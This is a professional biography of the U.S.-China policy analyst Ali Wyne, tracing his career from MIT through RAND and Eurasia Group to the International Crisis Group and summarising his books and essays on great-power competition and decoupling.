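# Ali Wyne: a professional biography, from RAND and Eurasia Group to the International Crisis Group

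## MIT and first research posts, to 2014

Ali Wyne is an American foreign-policy analyst who works on relations between the United States and China. Since January 2024 he has been senior research and advocacy adviser for U.S.-China at the International Crisis Group, an organisation that tries to prevent wars. He follows China policy in Congress and the executive branch for the group. He still held the post in May 2026, when the host of the Sinica podcast introduced him by that title in the episode *Constructive Strategic Stability*. He coauthored a 2013 book on the Singaporean statesman Lee Kuan Yew and wrote *America's Great-Power Opportunity* (2022).

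Most accounts of his career are biographical notes that he or an employer supplied. They probably come from the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The two most useful are his biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, and *Ali Wyne*, his staff page at his employer, Crisis Group. Their dates match wherever they overlap.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
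|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Bachelor's degrees in management science and political science |
| 2008–09 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Junior fellow, China Program |
| 2009–12 | Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School | Research assistant to Graham Allison |
| 2013 | U.S. State Department | Member of the team preparing Samantha Power for her confirmation hearing |
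| 2013–14 | Council on Foreign Relations | Part-time research assistant |
| 2014–15 | RAND Corporation | Adjunct staff |
| 2017 | Harvard Kennedy School | Master in Public Policy |
| 2017–20 | RAND Corporation | Policy analyst |
| 2020–23 | Eurasia Group | Senior analyst |
| From January 2024 | International Crisis Group | Senior research and advocacy adviser, U.S.-China |

Carnegie, the Belfer Center, the Council on Foreign Relations and RAND are think tanks, which study public policy and try to inform those who make it. The Belfer Center belongs to a university, and the Council is also a membership society. The State Department conducts American diplomacy. Eurasia Group is a political-risk consultancy that sells companies and investors analysis of how politics may affect them. Crisis Group does much of what a think tank does, but for the narrower purpose of preventing conflict. Its staff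 draft recommendations for easing tension between governments and try to persuade policymakers to adopt them.

Much of Wyne's later work concerns great-power competition, the idea that rivalry with China and Russia should organise U.S. foreign policy. The first Trump administration made the idea official in its National Security Strategy of December 2017, and Wyne traced the framework to that administration when he spoke to The Wire China in February 2026. When he left university, nine years before the strategy was published, his first two employers were already studying what a much stronger China would want, which is the question behind the doctrine.

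### MIT

Wyne had planned to become a mathematician. In *Ali Wyne*, an MIT alumni profile last edited in 2017, he traces his change of plan to the attacks of September 11, 2001, early in his third year of high school, and the debate over Iraq that followed. He took a year off before university, interned at Amnesty International, and came across *The Paradox of American Power* (2002), a book by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye about why the United States cannot manage the world alone. He wrote to Nye, who spoke with him for an hour in early 2004 and continued to advise him.

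At MIT, Wyne minored in economics alongside his two degrees. In *Number Crunching To Grand Strategy*, an autobiographical essay from about 2015, he gives his teachers much of the credit for his direction. Stephen Van Evera, a former editor of the journal *International Security*, taught him his first course on U.S. foreign policy. The political economist Suzanne Berger helped him with his writing and advised him on moving between academia and policy. The philosopher Joshua Cohen agreed to supervise a review essay on national security policy that Wyne hoped to publish as a second-year student. Cohen then deleted entire pages and told him it was nowhere near ready.

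MIT News also provides a record of Wyne's MIT years that does not depend on his own biographies. Its 2008 article *What role for America* describes him as a prolific opinion writer for the student newspaper and vice president of the Undergraduate Association, who had founded a group called Forum on American Progress in his first year. The group had just published a booklet of 25 student essays on what the United States should do to improve the world, and Wyne intended to send it to the winner of that November's presidential election. He hoped to enter politics one day. MIT News' *Awards Convocation* lists him as one of three winners of the Karl Taylor Compton Prize in May 2008. The prize is the highest honour MIT gives its students, according to Big Think's *Ali Wyne*.

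### Carnegie and the Belfer Center

Wyne turned his attention to China fairly late, after unsuccessful attempts to get into consulting. He noted that between his arrival at MIT in 2004 and his graduation in 2008, China's official military spending grew by almost 70 percent and its economy more than doubled. Observers were starting to describe the country as a potential superpower rival. On the advice of MIT's fellowships office, he applied to Carnegie's China Program, which interviewed him in February 2008 and accepted him.

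Junior fellows at the Carnegie Endowment work as assistants to its senior scholars for a fixed term. Several hundred universities nominate candidates, and the endowment picks about 15 new graduates a year, according to its *James C. Gaither Junior Fellows Program*. The endowment's *Carnegie Bulletin FAQ* lists duties that include doing research for publications, contributing to congressional testimony and organising briefings for scholars, journalists and officials.

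Wyne had two supervisors, Minxin Pei and Michael Swaine. Pei, who directed the China Program from 2004 to 2008 according to ChinaFile's *Minxin Pei*, worked on economic reform and governance in China and on democratisation in developing countries. His publications from those years, listed in Carnegie Endowment's *Minxin Pei*, include a book on the limits of "developmental autocracy" and a policy brief on corruption as a threat to China's future. Swaine, formerly of RAND, specialised in Chinese defence and foreign policy, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Michael D. Swaine*.

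Wyne's next post grew out of a summer job he had held while at MIT. Van Evera had put him in touch with Graham Allison, the director of the Belfer Center, who wanted a few hours of help a week with an essay. The research dealt with how and when the United States should use military force. Allison had served at senior levels in the Defense Department, and his *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, had changed how political scientists think about government decisions. Wyne kept in touch, sent him an update in mid-2009 as the Carnegie year was ending, and joined his research team that autumn. He stayed almost three years. He later wrote that the job had shaped how he reads news and commentary more than any other experience.

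A 2026 Harvard Kennedy School advertisement for a research assistant to Allison gives some idea of the duties, though they may have been different in 2009. The assistant would write analytic memos on China, contribute to op-eds, articles and book chapters, and prepare working groups and public events.

Wyne left the staff of the Belfer Center, which is part of Harvard Kennedy School, in 2012 and received his master's degree from the school in 2017, as the fuller note in National Endowment for Democracy's *Ali Wyne* shows. He therefore had only a bachelor's degree when he worked for Allison, including on a widely reviewed book. Crisis Group's shorter biography dates the Belfer post but not the Kennedy School degree, so a reader could easily suppose that he studied there first or worked at the center as a student.

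### The Lee Kuan Yew book

MIT Press published that book on February 1, 2013. *Lee Kuan Yew* (Allison, Blackwill and Wyne, 2013) collects the opinions of Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, who remained in the cabinet until 2011. Robert Blackwill, the second editor, was a former U.S. ambassador to India and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Lee interested the three men because he had advised Chinese leaders from Deng Xiaoping onwards and every American president since Richard Nixon.

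Wyne explained the method in *Lee Kuan Yew on the Future of China*, an August 2013 article in Diplomatic Courier. The editors interviewed Lee and read his collected speeches, interviews and press conferences, which fill ten volumes for 1950 to 1990 and ten more for 1990 to 2011. Allison and Blackwill wrote in The National Interest's *Lee Kuan Yew, Grand Master of Asia* that they spent about 18 months in a cycle of talking to Lee, reviewing what he had said elsewhere and going back to him with further questions. The editors then tried to imagine what the president taking office in January 2013 would most want to ask, and answered each question in Lee's words, adding no opinions of their own. Sodhy, who reviewed the book for a Georgetown University journal, counted ten chapters, the first eight about the future.

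This makes for quick reading, but a passage in the book is not necessarily Lee's reply to the question printed above it. Kenley (2018) pointed out in *Lee Kuan Yew*, a review in *Education About Asia*, that many of the answers date from the 1990s.

In May 2011 the editors asked Lee whether Chinese leaders were serious about displacing the United States as the leading power in Asia. "Of course. Why not?" he replied. China, with 1.3 billion people and a 4,000-year-old culture, had grown from a poor society into the world's second-largest economy, and he did not see how it could fail to want first place in Asia and eventually the world. He also did not expect China to accept a place in the postwar order built by the United States, as Germany and Japan had. He said China wanted to be accepted as China, "not as an honorary member of the West".

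Lee expected the Chinese to be patient about becoming number one. He thought their leaders had calculated that they needed 30 to 40 years of peace to catch up, perhaps 50, and that they could not lose if they competed only in economics and technology. He considered competition with the United States inevitable, but not conflict. Yet he also said that the Chinese would want to share the century with the Americans "as co-equals", which is hard to reconcile with wanting to be number one. The two statements may refer to different stages, parity first and primacy later, but the book has no commentary in which to explore this. The difference matters for policy because a president has more to negotiate about with a China that would settle for parity.

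Lee was more confident about the United States than many commentators of the day. Allison (2013) reported in *Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew Talks America's Strengths And Weaknesses*, an article for *Forbes*, that Lee expected the country to remain the sole superpower for at least two to three more decades. Lee cited its capacity for renewal, its many competing centres of excellence, its ability to attract and absorb foreign talent, and a birth rate above China's. He also saw an advantage in English, which he considered far easier for outsiders to learn than Chinese, and had once suggested to a Chinese leader that China adopt it as its first language. He had doubts about American politics, believing that presidents could not tackle the national debt and win re-election, and that campaigns rewarded packaging over the ability to govern.

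Lee also doubted that Americans would pay steady attention to Asia. He said they treat it like a film that they can pause while they deal with a crisis elsewhere and restart when they return, but Asia keeps changing in the meantime. Wyne still uses the comparison. In *What Trump Really Wants From China*, an April 2026 Carnegie podcast, he and Bateman discussed President Trump's postponement of a trip to Beijing because of the war in Iran (Bateman and Wyne, 2026). Asked whether American leaders were doomed to distraction, Wyne began his answer with Lee's film comparison.

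Reviews in 2013 were largely favourable. *Time* printed an excerpt from the China chapter, and the journalist Fareed Zakaria made the book his "Book of the Week" on CNN, according to Penguin Random House's *Lee Kuan Yew*. The Institute for Education, where Wyne was a fellow, reported early sales of nearly 25,000 print and digital copies. Minas (2013), in the London School of Economics review *Lee Kuan Yew*, called the book's contribution unique and praised its assembly and footnotes.

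Kenley's later review is more informative, because by 2018 he could check some of the predictions. Lee had said that China would not let an international court settle its territorial disputes in the South China Sea. China had since ignored a tribunal ruling from The Hague and built artificial islands with landing strips, and Kenley judged Lee's words prophetic. Other passages had dated, including those on Xi Jinping and North Korea, and Lee had not foreseen Donald Trump. Kenley also thought Lee meant some remarks to offend, such as his warning that immigrants from Mexico and further south might change American culture.

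His harshest complaint was that the editors were obsequious, but he supported it partly with praise that he wrongly attributed to them. The book's web page, Belfer Center's *Lee Kuan Yew*, shows that the former U.S. national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski praised Lee's alertness and the former South African president F. W. de Klerk praised his artistry as a statesman. Still, the editors chose to put pages of such praise at the front, and their format left little room for critics who say that Lee sacrificed individual liberty for Singapore's success.

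Wyne's credit for the book varies by source. Harvard Kennedy School's citation lists him as the third author. The Belfer Center's page credits "Interviews and selections by Graham Allison and Robert D. Blackwill, with Ali Wyne", and the center's press release, *Lee Kuan Yew* (2013), mentions only his "assistance". The heading of The Washington Times' review, *Lee Kuan Yew* (2013), omits him. In *New Book on Lee Kuan Yew*, a blog post announcing publication, Wyne wrote that he had spent much of the past two years on the book. None of these accounts specifies who did which tasks. Judging from the credits and Wyne's job as research assistant, Allison and Blackwill most likely led the interviews, and Wyne did a large part of the work on the twenty volumes.

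### Washington, 2013 to 2014

Early in 2013, a few months after Wyne had left the center's staff, Allison asked him to take a short assignment for a friend, Samantha Power, who was herself a former Carnegie junior fellow. President Obama later nominated her as ambassador to the United Nations, a post that requires Senate confirmation. According to Wyne, Power needed someone to do opposition research, which presumably meant searching her own record for anything opponents might use against her. He worked for her for about half a year.

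Biographies agree on the team but differ on his title. ChinaFile lists him as a "Senior Advisor" at the State Department, while The Org's *Ali Wyne*, an entry on a site that compiles staff listings, has "Special Assistant." Atlantic Council's *Ali Wyne* and Just Security's *Ali Wyne* give no title, only that he "worked on a team" from January to July 2013. War on the Rocks' *Ali Wyne* places him on Power's "transition team" until August. The Senate confirmed Power on August 1, which may explain the extra month. Either title could be formally correct, but neither conveys that this was a temporary research job.

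From 2013 to 2014 he worked for Blackwill as a part-time research assistant at the Council on Foreign Relations, helping him and Jennifer Harris with *War by Other Means* (2016). The book is about geoeconomics, the use of economic instruments such as trade, investment and sanctions for strategic ends. During the same period Wyne also sat on two of the Council's study groups, one on geoeconomics and one on American strategy towards China.

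In about 2015, Wyne said that Carnegie was the only job he had found through a known opening, and that every other post had come through someone he knew. His next post also came through a contact, when Blackwill introduced him to Richard Solomon, who was working at RAND on what the next president's grand strategy might be.

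## Harvard Kennedy School, RAND and the Atlantic Council, 2014 to 2020

Wyne worked at RAND twice and earned a master's degree in between. From 2014 to 2015 he was an adjunct staff member, working on particular projects without a regular post. He helped Solomon, a former ambassador, with a series of reports called "Strategic Rethink".

RAND is a nonprofit that says its clients include government agencies, foundations and private firms. The Pentagon and the armed services pay for much of its defence research through federally funded centres at RAND. The Army sponsors one of these, the Arroyo Center, which later produced a study that Wyne coauthored.

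RAND designed the series to give the president and his successor the elements of a national strategy. RAND's *Strategic Rethink* (2015), a notice of a briefing for Congress, lists its subjects as the Middle East, Europe and Russia, international economics, defence, climate change and cybersecurity. Dobbins, Solomon and colleagues (2015) wrote the first volume, *Choices for America in a Turbulent World*, about decisions that the 2016 presidential candidates were likely to debate. Hoehn, Solomon and colleagues (2017) summed up the series in *Exploring America's Role in a Turbulent World*. Neither lists Wyne as an author, so he probably contributed background research.

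The 2017 summary argued that policies for the third of Americans who had been left behind might do the most to restore the country's unity and its position in the world. Wyne came to a similar view in his essays of 2019 and 2020, giving American renewal priority over holding China back.

### The Kennedy School

While studying for his master's degree, Wyne was a course assistant to Joseph Nye, who had advised him since before university. He also worked part-time at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that focuses on relations between the United States and Europe. According to ChinaFile, he did research there for *The Long Game* (2016), a defence of President Obama's foreign policy by Derek Chollet, a former official in the Obama administration.

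As a student he also served on a working group on Asia policy for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, according to his Atlantic Council biography. His later biographies at ChinaFile and Crisis Group omit this. The Atlantic Council biography also lists research for former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and two other former officials, Wendy Sherman and Richard Stengel, but gives no dates.

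### Policy analyst at RAND

He returned to RAND in 2017 as a policy analyst in its Defense and Political Sciences Department and stayed until 2020. Only one RAND study appears to carry his name, *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer* (Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne, 2018), which was part of an Army project on the National Defense Strategy. It criticizes the Trump administration's National Security Strategy for describing the threats from Russia and China in identical terms.

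China's economy was worth $12.24 trillion in 2017, while Russia's was worth $1.58 trillion, slightly more than South Korea's. China spent about 4.3 times as much as Russia on its armed forces. The authors projected that this ratio would rise to 5.7 by 2040 if each country's military spending grew as fast as its economy, or to 9.5 if the faster growth of 2010 to 2017 continued.

The countries also behaved differently. Russia had attacked its neighbours, annexed territory and interfered in foreign elections, while China was gaining influence mainly through trade, investment and aid. In 2000 China was the largest source of imports for only two economies, Hong Kong and Macao. By 2016 it was the largest source for 49, which together made up more than half of the world economy. Wyne and his co-authors concluded that Russia was the more immediate threat and China the greater long-term challenge.

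They thought the United States could contain Russia with updated Cold War methods, including alliances, deterrence and sanctions, and could reduce Russia's income by producing more energy to hold down world prices. "China cannot be contained," they wrote, although they conceded that military containment could work for a while longer. They wanted Washington to help its Asian allies strengthen their defences and to compete harder in foreign markets, partly through free-trade areas across the Atlantic and the Pacific. They also advised Washington to shape China's Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because blocking it would look like an attempt to stifle China's legitimate growth.

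NSI's *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer* (2019) records that the three authors presented the study in April 2019 to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that gathers outside expertise. Andrey Kortunov, a Russian foreign-policy analyst, introduced the study to Russian readers and wrote that it had set off a lively discussion among American experts.

Wyne's other work for the Pentagon programme was more exploratory. In June 2019 he gave a talk, *Making Sense of Contemporary Geopolitics*, in which he doubted that the world was returning to the 1930s, because democracy and globalisation had become much more firmly established since then. That October he wrote a paper for the programme, *The American Psyche in a Newly Competitive Era*, and warned that his thoughts on great-power competition were at an early stage. He called competition "a means, not an end" and argued that a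 government that pursues it for its own sake will confuse activity with achievement and struggle to tell serious setbacks from minor ones. The paper contains an early version of the argument in his 2022 book.

### Part-time affiliations

During these years Wyne was also a nonresident fellow at two institutions, a part-time role in which he wrote and spoke under their names while employed elsewhere. One was the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where he belonged to the Scowcroft Center, which works on security. The National Endowment for Democracy and The New Republic list him as both a RAND policy analyst and a nonresident fellow at the council, so he still held the junior title in 2017 or later. By October 2018 the RAND study listed him as a nonresident senior fellow. He kept that title until at least October 2020, and the council now lists him as a former fellow. He used the senior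 title mostly in bylines, and the council published none of his four main essays of 2019 and 2020.

The other institution was the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. He was a fellow there from October 2018 at the latest until at least October 2020. The clearest product is a podcast episode, probably from June 2020, Modern War Institute's *Is Great-Power Competition a Strategy?*

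Less is publicly recorded about Wyne's two government roles. In January 2015 he became rapporteur for a working group of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the U.S. intelligence agencies. The rapporteur writes up the group's discussions, in which officials and scholars consider trends in world order. Wyne still held the role in October 2019. ChinaFile's biography also calls him a U.S. Army "Mad Scientist", the Army's name for participants in a programme that collects outside ideas about future warfare, including new technology. The biography gives no date and mentions no work he did for the programme.

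Despite that title, Wyne did not specialise in military technology. His writing on technology mostly concerned trade in chips and telecommunications equipment. The RAND study briefly recommends longer-range drones and submarines for the Pacific, and an essay he wrote with Kurt Campbell has a passage on cyberweapons. Neither the study nor the four essays dealt with AI.

### "Beyond Hawks and Doves"

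ChinaFile published the first of the four essays in September 2019, and RAND reissued it two days later as the commentary *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (2019). Wyne wanted to show that the usual division of China experts into hawks and doves did not reflect what they disagreed about. He began by discussing an open letter published in The Washington Post that July, in which about 100 experts argued against treating China as an existential threat. Michael Swaine, his former supervisor at Carnegie, wrote the letter with four others.

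Many of the signatories were persistent critics of Beijing. The lawyer Jerome Cohen, for instance, had long publicised its suppression of dissidents. Wyne inferred that most experts now agreed U.S. policy had to change but disagreed about what long-term relationship the United States should seek and how to achieve it. He returned to the point in a May 2020 essay questioning whether Washington had a consensus on China.

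He then turned to an essay by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who disputed the claim that four decades of engagement with China had failed. Critics of engagement said the United States had helped to build up a rival and should have contained it earlier. Wyne doubted that containment could have worked indefinitely, because China had 979 million people by the end of the 1970s and other countries wanted to sell to them. Containment would also have given up China's help against the Soviet Union. He thought an isolated China might have become more hostile, whereas China's actual dependence on American customers and chips limited its freedom to challenge the existing order.

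Wyne conceded that containment might have held China back for several decades, which weakens his case more than he seemed to notice. A delay of thirty years would have changed the military balance in Asia, and that is enough for a critic of engagement. His argument about the future is stronger. China was already rich by 2019, and if Washington cut ties, it might face an equally large rival over which it had less influence. He wanted the two governments to find a form of interdependence that kept the commercial benefits and reduced the security risks.

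### The decoupling debate

Decoupling means cutting some or all of the trade, investment and technology ties between the United States and China. Bateman (2020) wrote in *On Decoupling* that the two countries had already begun to reduce their interdependence in sensitive areas. In May 2020 President Trump suggested complete decoupling, telling Fox Business that the United States could "cut off the whole relationship" and save $500 billion. Farrell and Newman (2020) replied in *The Folly of Decoupling From China* that this was impossible as well as dangerous.

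That spring, Wyne had dealt with the more serious proposals in *How to Think about Potentially Decoupling from China* (2020), an article for The Washington Quarterly. The same issue carried *Partial Disengagement* (2020), which presented limited separation as a strategy for economic competition.

The case for decoupling is much better than Trump's version of it. American officials had hoped that trade would make China freer and more cooperative. Instead the Communist Party became richer and more repressive, and it militarised the South China Sea despite a pledge Xi Jinping made in 2015. Depending on such a country gives it a way to coerce you. Wyne quotes Lindsey Ford, who urged the United States and its partners in Brookings' *Refocusing the China Debate* to reduce their economic vulnerabilities and plan a joint response to Chinese pressure in a crisis.

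By Wyne's own figures, foreign companies were projected to supply 82.5 percent of China's semiconductors in 2020. If China intended to end that dependence anyway, the United States had another reason to use its advantage before losing it.

Wyne agreed that the United States should rely less on Chinese components for its most sensitive technologies, and he quoted Senator Chris Coons's call for "a higher fence around a small yard". But he had doubts about a faster and wider break with China.

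Wyne was sceptical about how much the United States could achieve alone. China exported 12.5 percent less to America in 2019, but more to Europe and Southeast Asia. Its share of world exports was slightly higher at the end of that year than in mid-2018, when the first Trump tariffs hit. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that Washington was trying to restrain, had record sales of $122 billion and reportedly made a phone with no American parts. Wyne granted that China had been reducing its dependence before the tariffs, but he feared that American pressure would speed this up and produce a stronger competitor sooner. The trade figures support this less than they appear to, because a country that can find other buyers for its goods may still be unable to find other suppliers of advanced chips.

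He also doubted that other countries would follow. Japan was strengthening military ties with the United States while negotiating a trade agreement with China and South Korea. Britain had decided in January 2020 to let Huawei play a limited part in its 5G network, despite intense American pressure.

The British example did not last. By October, in the Carnegie essay *Four Principles to Guide U.S. Policy Toward China* (2020), Wyne noted that Britain had promised to remove all Huawei equipment from its 5G networks by 2027 and that France would effectively phase it out by 2028. He thought China was contributing to its own encirclement by bullying other countries during the pandemic. He may well have been right, but the allies had still moved further in a few months than a reader of his spring article would have expected.

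Wyne thought it improbable that China would replace the United States as the leading power. China's total debt had reached about 310 percent of its annual output, and its working-age population would fall by 73 million between 2018 and 2030. He expected a long, tense coexistence without a winner. He also found it unclear whether China wanted to run a world order, though the RAND study had stated that China seriously aspired to inherit American leadership. Wyne may have changed his mind, or a coauthor may have written that sentence.

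Some commentators hoped that fear of China would unite Americans and push them to fix their own problems. Wyne thought it might, but less readily than fear of the Soviet Union had, because China offered no universal ideology and only 31 percent of Americans wanted to contain it. He preferred measures that would benefit the United States regardless of what China did. For example, he wanted to return federal spending on science and technology research to its average share of the budget during the Cold War. The share had fallen from 3.6 percent in 1965 to 1.7 percent in 2017.

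He concluded that "selective, considered decoupling" might make the United States more competitive, while a sweeping break could help China. This is close to what officials later called de-risking, or reducing dependence on another country in selected sectors while keeping most economic ties. He therefore disagreed with supporters of partial decoupling mostly about pace and scope. He did not say how to decide which technologies to restrict, which is the difficult part, since chips go into both phones and weapons.

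### Escalation and nationalism

Campbell and Wyne (2020) published *The Growing Risk of Inadvertent Escalation Between Washington and Beijing* on August 16 in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Campbell was then head of the Asia Group, a consultancy, and in 2021 became the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, according to the Belfer Center.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a clash grows into a larger conflict that neither government intended. Campbell and Wyne reviewed China's actions in the first half of 2020, including a new security law for Hong Kong, more military flights near Taiwan and a border fight in which 20 Indian soldiers died. They listed five possible explanations, ranging from coincidence to a coordinated push for advantage, and did not choose among them.

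Their warning holds under any of the five. American leaders, preoccupied with the pandemic and unrest at home, might act to prove their resolve and underestimate how well China could fight in its own region. Chinese leaders might press ahead and underestimate America's willingness to respond.

Washington and Moscow had managed similar risks with rules for military encounters, beginning with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and China had much less in place. One reason was that Beijing thought such rules would make it safer for American forces to operate near its coast. Campbell had earlier compared such rules to "giving seat belts to speeders". Chinese leaders also expected their power to grow and did not want to limit it, and they preferred to keep American forces uncertain about China's capabilities. Both governments also often suspended military contacts to show displeasure.

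The essay ends by calling for confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War. The advice is sensible, but Campbell and Wyne have just explained why China would refuse such measures, and they suggest nothing that might change its mind.

The passage on cyberweapons relies on a scenario from Michael Klare of Hampshire College in which one side disables command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and the other launches its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes Campbell and Wyne on the subject. It examines how both countries organise for cyber conflict and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation cannot be dismissed.

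Wyne wrote the last of the four essays, *America, Don't Try to Out-China China*, with Jessica Chen Weiss, a Cornell professor who studies Chinese nationalism. The New York Times published it online on September 2, 2020. Crisis Group lists it a day later under a slightly different title, probably that of the print edition. Wyne had used "out-China" in his Pentagon paper the year before, when he warned that the United States could end up competing on Beijing's terms.

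Weiss and Wyne argued that Chinese nationalism rallies people at home but alarms governments abroad, so it will probably defeat China's bid for world leadership over time. They warned that American nationalism would interrupt this process, give Chinese citizens a reason to support Xi, make partners less willing to cooperate, and drive away people of Chinese heritage who contribute to the American economy. They recommended that the United States conduct fewer and better-chosen military patrols near China, avoid any hint of seeking regime change, and offer asylum to refugees from Hong Kong. They also criticised a reported plan to ban all Communist Party members and their families from visiting the United States, since the party had about 92 million members and many had joined to help their careers.

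The weakness of this approach is that other people have to wait. Chinese nationalism may fail in the long run, but Hong Kong was losing its freedoms in 2020. Weiss and Wyne did acknowledge a related problem. Beijing had sometimes answered American moves with symbolic gestures, which they said might satisfy nationalists for a while or encourage them over the long run.

### Bylines in 2020

Wyne's bylines from these months differ on where he worked. The editor's note above the Lawfare essay lists him at the Atlantic Council, but the line at the end lists him as a senior analyst at Eurasia Group. The New York Times essay in September and the Carnegie essay on October 30 mention only the Atlantic Council and the Modern War Institute. An undated Modern War Institute biography, which also does not mention Eurasia Group, says he left RAND in 2020 and had a contract with the publisher Polity for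 a book on great-power competition.

Most likely, he spent part of 2020 without a full-time post, joined Eurasia Group near the end of the year, and had his Lawfare byline updated afterwards. But he may have joined by August and left the firm out of his other bylines.

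## Eurasia Group and the book on great-power competition, 2020 to 2023

Wyne was a senior analyst at Eurasia Group for about three years and left at the end of 2023. He covered U.S.-China relations and great-power competition in the firm's Global Macro-Geopolitics practice, which studied forces that affect many markets at once. The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded the firm in 1998. Its clients, mostly companies, banks and investors, might ask whether a tariff is likely to last or how a crisis over Taiwan would affect a factory in China.

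Eurasia Group's work differed from RAND's. The Army paid for RAND's 2018 study of Russia and China, but the study is public and ends with recommendations for the government. A consultancy keeps much of its analysis for subscribers, who usually care more about what Washington will do than what it should do. Little of what Wyne wrote for clients is public, so the best evidence of his views in these years is what he published elsewhere.

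One of those publications, a July 2022 essay for the journal *Asia Policy*, probably resembles a client briefing. *The Evolving Geopolitics of Economic Interdependence between the United States and China* (Wyne, 2022) opens by forecasting that relations would keep getting worse as both governments soured on their economic ties, and that this would shape but not determine Asia's economy. Most of its "policy implications" are also predictions, whereas Wyne's book is about what the United States should do.

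### How the book came about

Wyne had doubts about the concept of great-power competition before he joined Eurasia Group. In June 2019 he told Carnegie Council (2019), a New York institute that studies ethics in international affairs, that speakers at Washington events now announced a new era of great-power competition almost as throat-clearing. He thought the idea had gained influence faster than people had worked out what it meant.

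He started writing in earnest late that year. According to CSIS's *Book Event* (2022), he interviewed dozens of people in 2020, many of whom later served in the Biden administration. At first he had only a critique, and people who heard it kept asking him, "Then what?" He told Carnegie Council in May 2022 that he wrote the last chapter to answer them and used "opportunity" in the title instead of "competition", which he had considered. Polity published Wyne's *America's Great-Power Opportunity* (2022) in Britain that April and in the United States in July. Russia invaded Ukraine after he had submitted the manuscript, so he added an afterword in March.

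Shifrinson (2020) had already made Wyne's central complaint, writing in The Washington Quarterly that "competition is not a strategy". Wyne's 2022 article in the same journal, "Great-Power Competition Isn't a Foreign Policy", states the same thesis in its title. But Shifrinson thought that talk of competition concealed an emerging strategy, which he called "neo-primacy", while Wyne worried that the phrase "great-power competition" could justify almost any strategy.

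### The argument

Wyne accepts much of the 2017 National Security Strategy's account of the world. The United States has less relative power than at the end of the Cold War, and China and Russia are more able and willing to challenge it. He thinks "great-power competition" describes this reasonably well.

Wyne objects to treating great-power competition, a description of world affairs, as a policy. In a passage quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *How the 'great power competition' model leads to costly entanglements* (2022), he compares competition between states to the balance of power, a feature of world affairs that does not determine what a government should do. A president cannot decide whether to pay for a port in Africa, for instance, just from knowing that China is seeking influence there. Scholars disagree about what a great power is and what counts as competition, and Wyne warns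 that a popular and elastic idea is "vulnerable to misappropriation".

Wyne described three dangers of defining foreign policy by a country's rivals in The China Project's *Is America's foreign policy too reactive around China?* (2022), an interview with Kaiser Kuo, the host of Sinica. A government that does this may compete with its rivals everywhere, which would speed up its relative decline. It may also overestimate their strategic skill. And it may come to see any cooperation with them as foolish or weak, even on pandemics or arms control, where Wyne thinks the United States cannot protect its own interests alone.

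Wyne develops the point about strategic skill in much of his writing from 2022. In early 2020 China seemed to have controlled the coronavirus while the United States was struggling. Wyne told James Lindsay in a CFR podcast that a shrewder Chinese government would have used the moment to win over other countries. It could have eased the pressure on Taiwan and Hong Kong, completed an investment agreement with the European Union and forgiven some of the debt that poorer countries owed it. Instead it alienated other countries. In *The US’ Great-Power Opportunity*, Wyne cites the tariffs China put on Australian goods after Australia asked for an inquiry into the origins of the virus. The EU then paused the investment agreement, and the Quad, which groups the United States with Australia, India and Japan, gained momentum.

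Wyne calls both rivals "self-limiting". In the book, he assumes that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power and asks whether it could. He told Kuo that this was a "cheeky evasion" of the question of what China wants, which he does not claim to know. He thinks China would struggle even to dominate Asia while it is on bad terms with the region's other strong countries.

He also doubts that economic size alone would make China the dominant power. In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Ali Wyne* (2022), he pointed out that the American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the dominant power only after the Second World War. China would need a reserve currency, a strong network of allies and an idea of world order that other rich countries found attractive.

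Wyne expected China to have the largest economy eventually, and his Asia Policy essay cited an International Monetary Fund forecast that it would reach about 94 percent of the size of America's by 2027. The gap widened instead, and in 2024 China's economy was less than two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates. The wider gap supports his case against a power transition, but his use of the forecast also shows how far he shared the expectations he was trying to calm.

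Wyne finds historical comparisons tempting but mostly misleading. He objects to the Cold War comparison mainly because it leads Americans to expect a clear victory. The United States defeated Japan and Germany and outlasted the Soviet Union, but he sees no reason to think that China or Russia will collapse in the same way. The book lists nine differences from the Cold War. One is that the American economy is deeply entangled with China's, whereas it barely interacted with the Soviet Union's.

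In 2019 Wyne had rejected the comparison with the 1930s. He now added that a long global depression looked unlikely and that China and Russia face tighter constraints than Germany and Japan did. He is less convincing on the comparison with the years before 1914, when Europe's powers traded heavily with one another and still went to war. Wyne replies that leaders today cannot claim ignorance of where brinkmanship leads. That knowledge ought to make them careful, but it does not guarantee it.

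As in 2020, he expects a long coexistence without a winner, which he now calls "competitive coexistence". The last chapter offers eight principles for managing it:

1. Put the renewal of America's own competitive advantages first.
2. Treat the country's example at home as a precondition for competing abroad.
3. Do not use fear of rivals as a crutch.
4. Make renewal at home an explicit aim of foreign policy, not a hoped-for side effect.
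5. Enlist allies in projects that have a purpose beyond opposing China or Russia.
6. Accept the limits of what the United States can achieve alone.
7. Look for cooperation that makes competition less dangerous.
8. Shift attention to the Asia-Pacific in earnest, with an economic focus.

He explains the first with advice from his childhood swimming coach. A swimmer should glance at the other lanes every few breaths, but one who keeps looking left and right will lose speed. He applied this to technology when he spoke to Kuo. Export controls, which limit sales of certain goods abroad, had caused real trouble for Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, and some were necessary for security. But he doubted that they would work for long if the United States acted alone. He wanted the country to put most of its effort into improving its own technology.

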